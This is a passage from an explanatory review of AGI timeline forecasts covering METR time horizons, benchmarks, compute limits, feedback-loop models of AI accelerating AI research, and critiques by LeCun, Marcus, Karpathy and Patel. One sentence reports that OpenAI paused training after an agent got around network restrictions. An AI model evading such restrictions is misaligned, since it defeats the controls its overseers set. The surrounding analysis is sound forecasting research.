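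Naam concludes from such data that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates built on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would grow that much in only about 20 or 21 months, but Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly.

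Progress on OpenAI's tasks seems to roughly match the benchmark trend at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit is crude, especially at 80%, where it relies on tasks far longer than that horizon. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

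An 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 12.9 times to reach 2,000 hours. It would get there in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2034 if it doubled every 207 days. If the 80% horizon is growing as slowly as the crude fit implies, it would take much longer.

### Whether a year-long horizon would be AGI

An AI system with a year-long time horizon on METR's tasks would be exceptionally good at software work. It would still not meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which includes jobs that depend on negotiating or caring for people, or the definition of HLMI, which includes physical work.

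In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects mainly that AI systems are unreliable, because a system that fails half the time can't be left to do a job. He also points out that Mythos Preview reaches the limit of METR's tasks only at the 50% success threshold, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%.

A 50% success rate is enough for some work. If attempts are cheap and a correct result is easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof, people can run the system until it succeeds. If attempts were independent, at least one in four would succeed 94% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of retries would have raised the share it solved much above two-thirds.

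A year-long horizon matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research, because that research is largely software work. A forecaster who treats the 2028 date as the arrival of AGI assumes either that automated research would quickly produce the other abilities AGI needs, or that skill in software carries over to other jobs.

### The Capabilities Index and exhausted benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the horizon would double about every four months.

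That agrees with the later METR readings, but only weakly confirms them, because the rule comes from comparing the same models on both measures. The index is more useful as a check on single results, because it doesn't depend on METR's few long tasks. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview was not far off the index's trend. But no score on the index corresponds to human-level ability, so using it to forecast a date for AGI requires an assumption about where that level lies.

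Epoch AI also tested whether progress had sped up. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, because a computer can check the answers. On a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, Epoch found no acceleration but had too little earlier data to rule it out.

Hard benchmarks now run out quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often do so within two years of release, and two recent examples were faster:

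- ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score was below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9% on another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.
- FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier exhausted.

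These results are hard to reconcile with a claim that progress has stalled, but they don't show how close AI is to AGI. Test designers often pick questions because current models fail them, so scores start near zero, and companies can then train their models on similar problems. A model can also score higher on tests while becoming less helpful. In *AI #197*, Zvi found OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

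Replacing a test once models can complete most of its tasks takes a lot of labor. METR would need 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

### What could slow the trends

Extending a trend line assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. These include the rising budgets and better methods behind Amodei's January 2025 forecast, and better tools for models to use. Mother Jones notes that the money and computing power behind recent gains are not certain to continue.

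Spending on training compute can't keep multiplying for long. If a company wants four times as much compute every year, and each dollar buys 40% more than it did the year before, its spending must almost triple each year. A $1 billion training budget would grow to about $67 billion after four years and $190 billion after five. Chip factories, power stations and grid connections also take years to build, so a company may be unable to get the computing power even if it has the money.

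The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason to expect this is that companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly only because it started as a small share of training. Once it takes up a large share, spending on it can grow only about as fast as total training spending, so part of the recent acceleration would have been a one-off gain.

A slowdown would delay the dates considerably. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and every 207 days after that, it reaches a working year in about August 2029 instead of mid-2028. If it doubles only once a year from 2027, the date is about August 2031.

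METR staff looked for such limits in unpublished data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They did not expect algorithms, computing power or data to slow progress much over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed their minds several times during the work. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

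In the same investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause matters for Ord's forecast because a trend that depends on spending will slow when budgets grow more slowly, while better methods could sustain it for longer.

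The time horizons in METR's tracker show no sign of a slowdown so far, which is another reply to people who expect one. This is only modest evidence, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for years beforehand. METR makes this point when explaining why it doesn't fit a levelling-off curve.

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing.

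A two-week pause in progress delays the projected date by only two weeks if progress then resumes at its old rate. A lasting change of pace would matter far more. If the doubling time had lengthened from four months to eight in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in early 2031 instead of mid-2028.

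## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The trends could also speed up, because AI systems may increasingly help to build their successors. AI has improved quickly at software work, which makes up much of AI research. Many of the earliest predicted dates for AGI rely on this speedup. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that companies plan to automate AI research first "so they can go faster".

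### The feedback loop

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI takes over coding, including the code for experiments on new models.
2. It then takes over the rest of research, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results.
3. A company can now run thousands of AI researchers at once, so its software improves faster.
4. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

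A machine that can design better machines might not cause an "intelligence explosion", although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Each improvement adds research effort, but it may also use up an easy idea and leave harder ones. In industries from farming to chipmaking, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

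Economists summarise this contest in one number, r. If cumulative research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times:

software quality ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Quality here means efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing, quality has doubled.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software quality doubles the speed of research. To double quality again, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

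Small differences in r matter a great deal. In this illustration, the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

When r is 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than five years. That is impossible, so at some point r would have to fall or the company would run short of something else.

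### Partial automation and scarce chips

The table assumes that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the rest limits the gain. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, and AI makes coding instant. The same work now takes 20 hours, so research goes twice as fast. Even a perfect coding system can't improve on that. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, then:

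overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

If AI made 90% of the work instant, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, so a company could automate most of its research without seeing a dramatic change in speed.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies a similar limit to the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce. The company says they merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If other work had taken half of their time and strictly limited what they could finish, their output could at most have doubled. So either AI also sped up the other work, or coding had taken far more than half of their time, or many of the extra lines were of little use. Kwa says his conclusions are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

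Chips could impose a similar limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company has enough chips to test ten ideas a week, a thousand AI researchers can't test more than ten. They could still choose better ideas, or find ways to test them on smaller models. Whether that would be enough depends on how many good ideas can be recognized only at full scale.

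In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, since a company that can swap one for the other will buy more of whichever gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others, which would be a much better but expensive test.

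AI may also improve some parts of a model's development much more than others. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), agents should do well at tasks where they can test many ideas cheaply, such as finding better ways to prompt a model. They should find it harder to improve pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive.

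This could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's computing, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no computing. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until AI can help with the other process. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

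### Estimating r

If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that quality triples each year, and that research effort, a mixture of people and computing, also triples:

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

This estimate falls exactly on the threshold between acceleration and fading, but it is too uncertain for that to mean much. Estimates of yearly growth in software quality range from 2.5-fold for pre-training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Companies publish little about how they train recent models, and total staff numbers are a poor guide to the number of researchers.

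Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The effect on r depends on how large that share has become, which outsiders don't know.

A second unknown is how much better AI adds to research effort before it can do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If u is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point on the index, the strength of the whole loop is:

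loop strength = r × 6.5 × u

The 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when software quality grows about 2.7-fold. The loop sustains itself if its strength exceeds 1, meaning progress would accelerate even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. With r at 1, u must exceed about 15% for this to happen. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that u has been about 9% since coding agents came out, which gives a loop strength of 0.59.

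That estimate depends on r being right. Keeping their other assumptions and changing only the growth of software quality gives:

| Yearly growth in software quality | r | Gain per index point needed | Loop strength at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.23 |

At the highest published estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. The 9% figure is also doubtful, because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. If they exaggerate, the true gain is smaller. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

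A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. At a strength of 0.59, a 10% improvement from some outside cause leads to a further 5.9%, then 3.5%, then 2.1%. The total approaches 24%:

10% ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 24%

If the company keeps adding people and chips, software could therefore improve 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop, and the pace would still depend on those additions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. Small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1, although progress can still be rapid in the second case. A company's number could rise above 1 some time before any acceleration becomes visible.

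### From biological anchors to the AI Futures model

The best-known earlier model, which Ajeya Cotra produced in 2020, had no such loop. She compared the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with several biological quantities. The low end was the computing a human brain does by the age of 30, which might be about 10²⁴ operations, at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ a second. The high end was the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted these and other estimates, then estimated when a company could afford that much computing. Her median date was about 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

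Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, whether or not AI helped to find them. If software quality triples each year, the computing needed halves in under eight months. Cotra's forecast date also depended on how much weight each anchor got, and the anchors differed by a factor of 10¹⁷. Sarma and colleagues say that more recent models based on computing have central dates in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions.

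*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, centres on AI speeding up AI research. AI takes over coding at a fictional company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. The company runs 200,000 copies of its coding system, but its methods improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments and judgement still take time. Progress speeds up more sharply once AI also takes over the judgement. The group meant the scenario as a planning tool, not a literal forecast.

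In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which calculates dates for a series of milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, a system that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The next is a system that could also replace the human researchers, and the last is superintelligence. The model uses METR's time horizons, and later updates also draw on AI companies' revenue and on estimates of how much AI raises a researcher's productivity.

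In December the group expected slower progress than *AI 2027* had described, but in April 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier because AI had become better at programming. By then Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

Press reports in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline to 2034 caused some confusion. He expected superintelligence in 2034 and autonomous coding in the early 2030s. Most of the six-year gap between 2034 and the April forecast of mid-2028 exists because the dates are for different milestones, rather than because the forecast changed over those three months.

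Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their forecasts differ by two years, so the model alone doesn't determine the date. The model also isn't independent of the trend lines. Extending METR's time horizon to a working year, at one doubling every four months, gives mid-2028 too, which is unsurprising because time horizons are among the model's main inputs. Forecasters also have to avoid counting AI's help with research twice, since the recent trend already includes some of it.

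### Measuring AI's help with research

AI companies now publish some evidence of how strong the feedback loop is. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure research speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This helps explain how Anthropic could report such a steep rise in September and still find no sustained doubling of its pace.

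METR's estimate two months later was higher. The doubled pace that it found at Anthropic rests on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If chips contributed no more than before, software research must have sped up even more. Cunningham and colleagues put yearly growth at 4- to 5-fold for training compute and threefold for software quality. On a natural-log scale, compute adds about 1.5 a year and software 1.1, for a total of 2.6. To reach 1.9 times that total, or 4.9, with the same contribution from compute, software has to add 3.4, about three times its old rate. AI may not account for all of that increase.

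Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. Those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. Under the formula for partial automation, a twelvefold gain on about 73% of the work, with none on the rest, would make research three times as fast. The staff may also be exaggerating. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, in a May review, for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

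Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released, so in this case company insiders have relevant information that outsiders lack. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks that explanation fails once the internal models are included.

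Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the redacted details could help rivals go faster. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

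### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace at which AI's capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company announced on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

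A day earlier, the company had written in a safety report that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report covers only that model, while the other statement concerns the direction of the company's research. The November decision is therefore partly a forecast, and it would be a mistake to use it as a measurement of research speed.

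Outside reviewers had been more willing to believe that the threshold was close. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in mid-July. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

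The result surprised some people who follow this closely. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### Research that people accept

More research helps only if the results are good. When OpenAI announced its "automated research intern", its agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

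Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

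Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, and the original authors might judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Companies have also released stronger models since. But the agents failed at judgement rather than coding, as one would expect from the argument about partial automation. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar pattern when models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff didn't want to use. These failures may not last long if models' judgement improves as quickly as their coding has. If it improves slowly, the time researchers spend on work that needs judgement will limit how much AI can speed up research.

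### Whether the loop will sustain itself

Part of the public argument about "recursive self-improvement" is over what the term means. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe three meanings: any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and AI that improves itself with no people involved. They avoid using it as a technical term because these different meanings have caused so much confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest meaning, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, and says "We are not there yet". Someone using the loosest meaning could say that recursive self-improvement began years ago.

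Forecasters do disagree about speed. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself. The doubled pace METR reported is consistent with their estimate, because a loop of strength 0.59 could produce a speed-up of about that size. But their calculation came before METR's report, and Cunningham and Whitfill describe it as very loose. In their July note, they list many reasons why an acceleration might not last, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

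Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he concluded that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. OpenAI's November figures weaken that point because they show that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. He also objected that spending and other inputs explain much of the recent progress, which is harder to dismiss while METR's best evidence against it remains secret.

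In a September 2026 paper, more than twenty researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce AGI quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that other work requires. Computers can check whether a program runs faster, so AI could become superhuman at making software more efficient while improving slowly at jobs where success is hard to measure or good training data is scarce. AI research would then accelerate, but AI would still fall short of LEAP's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. But better AI could also earn companies more money to spend on chips and data, which would help the broad abilities catch up.

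Forecasters who have studied these questions for hundreds of hours still reach very different dates. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Their median dates were roughly 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil. Erdil later co-wrote a study of past software research. Its estimates imply that progress would not accelerate without additional feedback, such as AI doing the research. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later. By April 2026 he gave even odds of an automated coder by mid-2028, even though it would be able to do far fewer jobs than the system he was asked about in 2023.

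## Arguments that present methods will fall short

Forecasts that extend trend lines or rely on AI speeding up AI research assume that today's methods can produce AGI. Critics of those methods reach three conclusions that people often conflate in public debate. Some say that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become AGI at any size. Some say that AGI needs another breakthrough or two, which could come next year or in thirty years. Others say only that present methods need more time than company leaders expect. The 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI could have held either of the first two views.

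### Predicting the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. His argument, as Kahn (2026) reported it in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To plan, a system must be able to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. In the physical world, this takes a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave, and a system can learn one only from rich data such as video.
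3. LLMs learn mainly by predicting text, so they don't acquire a world model.
4. LLMs will therefore never reach human-level intelligence.

He still held this view in September 2026, when he told an audience in Paris that LLMs would not lead to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He doesn't deny that they are useful or that they sell.

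LeCun supports the second step with a calculation, which Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reproduces. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at 3 bytes each, which makes 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

By this count, a small child has seen more data than an LLM has read. But one moment of vision looks much like the next, so most of the child's data is repetitive, far more so than text. People born blind also learn to reason and plan, though they still have touch, sound and movement to learn from.

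LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a robot has to put a full cup on a shelf. A JEPA-style system turns the camera image into a compact description of the scene, such as where the cup is and how far it tilts. For each movement the robot could make, the system predicts the description that would follow. The robot then makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Predicting a description is easier than predicting every pixel because the system can ignore details like the flicker of light on the table. According to Brown University (2026), AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop such models. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in being right, as do the heads of the LLM companies.

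Later evidence has weakened the first step of LeCun's argument the most. At Davos in January 2026, he said he could not imagine agentic systems that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. By then, programmers were already giving long projects to agents built on LLMs. In July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and found that this had happened without visible progress on world models. Either LLMs learn to predict consequences well enough from text, at least in software, or agents can do a lot without predicting them. The third step is also weaker now, because companies train their models on images and sound as well as text.

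LeCun could reply that software is unusually easy for AI because it consists of text and a programmer can rerun a program that fails, whereas a physical mistake, such as dropping a cup, often can't be undone. His argument is strongest for physical work, so it matters a great deal for HLMI but much less for LEAP's definition of AGI or Legg's minimal AGI.

LeCun often cites the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive anywhere, as in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). The obstacle is probably learning rather than hardware, since people can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, as Patel (2025) points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. But LeCun's explanation of the learning problem could still be wrong. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen would be a good test. LeCun would look right if a JEPA-based robot could do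 it after a few hours' practice while LLM-based robots failed despite far more training, and wrong if an LLM-based robot did it first. If AMI Labs succeeded within a few years, LeCun would be right about LLMs, but AGI might still come early.

### Reliability and unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases far from it. Because real work keeps producing unfamiliar cases, he concludes that errors are built into the approach, which is why he objects to METR's 50% success threshold.

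Others share the premise about generalisation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI at Tesla, gave an example a month earlier in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had written a small chatbot program with his own routine for synchronising eight chips. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard routine, which is common online, and failed to account for his deliberate choice to leave it out.

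The main reply is that error rates fall as models improve. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that makes errors on 0.1% succeeds 90% of the time. Wiblin thinks this is roughly how coding agents became useful in late 2025. In his account, more data, computing power and reinforcement learning made errors rare enough that delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it yourself.

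If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, requiring 99% success instead of 50% would shorten the longest task a model could manage by a factor of about 69 (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99). If that length doubled every four months, models would recover the lost factor in about two years, so unreliability would delay AGI without preventing it.

But failures aren't spread evenly across tasks, since models fail some of METR's tasks on every attempt. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, AI should have a 50% time horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. If those horizons were, for example, two working years (4,000 hours) and one working day (8 hours), the ratio between them would be 500, whereas independent slips would give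 a ratio of about 7. The 90% horizon would have to double about nine times to reach 4,000 hours, which would take three years at four months per doubling.

Marcus is therefore right that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to whether AI can work reliably. His claim that this unreliability is permanent has less support. By January 2026 Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents and reported that their mistakes were now "subtle conceptual errors" of the kind a hasty junior developer makes, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Such errors are an improvement on broken syntax, but they are harder to catch.

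There is also some evidence that models can go beyond what people have already worked out. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an ordinary language model had disproved a well-known conjecture about how often points can lie exactly one unit apart. All the ingredients were already in the mathematical literature, so a sceptic can call the result recombination, but much human mathematics is recombination too. The result did not change Wiblin's timeline.

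### Learning on the job

Karpathy begins his case for a longer timeline by comparing an AI agent to an intern. He said in October 2025 that nobody would hire an agent for that role because the models weren't intelligent enough and couldn't use a computer properly. They also had no continual learning, so a model would not remember the next day what someone had explained to it.

Karpathy compares a model's two kinds of memory to human ones. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold a hazy recollection of everything it has read. Its context window, the text it is currently processing, works like short-term memory. Patel quantified the difference for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The model stored about 0.07 bits for each token it read in training, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. The context is lost when the session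 ends. People seem to turn some of each day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, but Karpathy sees no equivalent in LLMs.

When asked why this should take ten years rather than one or fifty, he cited intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He said the problems looked solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". He also had evidence from one experiment, in which he rebuilt a network for reading digits that LeCun had published in 1989. Applying 33 years of better algorithms halved its error rate, and reducing it further took more data and computing. He expects this to require many improvements together, including three to five more major updates to how companies train LLMs.

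Two months later he was using agents for about 80% of his coding, up from 20% in November. This weakens part of his case, because he had agreed with Patel that the models' trouble with original code was one reason for his longer timeline. It doesn't affect his point about memory. The Decoder's account of his change of mind doesn't include a new date for AGI.

Patel emphasizes continual learning more than Karpathy does. AI companies spend heavily on teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this spending is a waste if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He gives the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a company could easily train a model to do that. Patel replies that other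 laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that nobody will build a new training programme for every small part of every job.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected models to learn on the job by 2029 could still profit until then by selling models trained to use Excel. Its spending shows what it expects over the next year or two, and perhaps that it is unsure.

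In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, according to a summary of his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. In December he expected companies to release something called continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps another 5 to 10 years away and AGI in the next decade or two. He admits that earlier bottlenecks were overcome without producing AGI, and says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. He expects to still be identifying new things that AI lacks in 2030, which is candid but makes his position hard to refute.

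The usual reply is that models may not need to learn as people do. *When Memories Get Good* describes how long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could substitute for that kind of learning. A model would keep notes on its work and read them at the start of each session. This avoids catastrophic forgetting, the main technical obstacle to updating the weights, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

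Patel objects to the amount of computing required. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) reports that he called an expansion from 2 million tokens to 1 billion implausible. In a standard LLM, every token attends to every other, so computing grows with the square of the input's length, and an input 500 times as long takes 250,000 times the computing. Newer designs reduce this by letting each token attend to only some of the others. A billion tokens may also be more than a job requires. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute through a 2,000-hour working year would take in 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens. Notes a twelfth as long would fit into 2 million tokens.

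Whether a model's notes are enough depends on the skill. Notes can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but they are less likely to convey how to spot a macrophage. The model could, however, include labelled pictures.

Researchers inside AI companies have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei cited "some evidence" when he disagreed with Patel in August 2025. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way in 2026", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). By July, Wiblin could see no progress on it. But he saw that coding agents had become useful anyway, so the missing ability had mattered less for software than Patel's guests had suggested. However, the code and documentation of a long software project record much of its history, and many jobs leave no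 such record.

### Work that is hard to check

Models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, largely because of how reinforcement learning works. Karpathy describes a model attempting a maths problem a hundred times while a program checks each answer. If three attempts succeed, training makes every step in those three more likely, including any wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields only one piece of information, whether its answer was right. The method still works in these fields because a computer can check millions of attempts at almost no cost.

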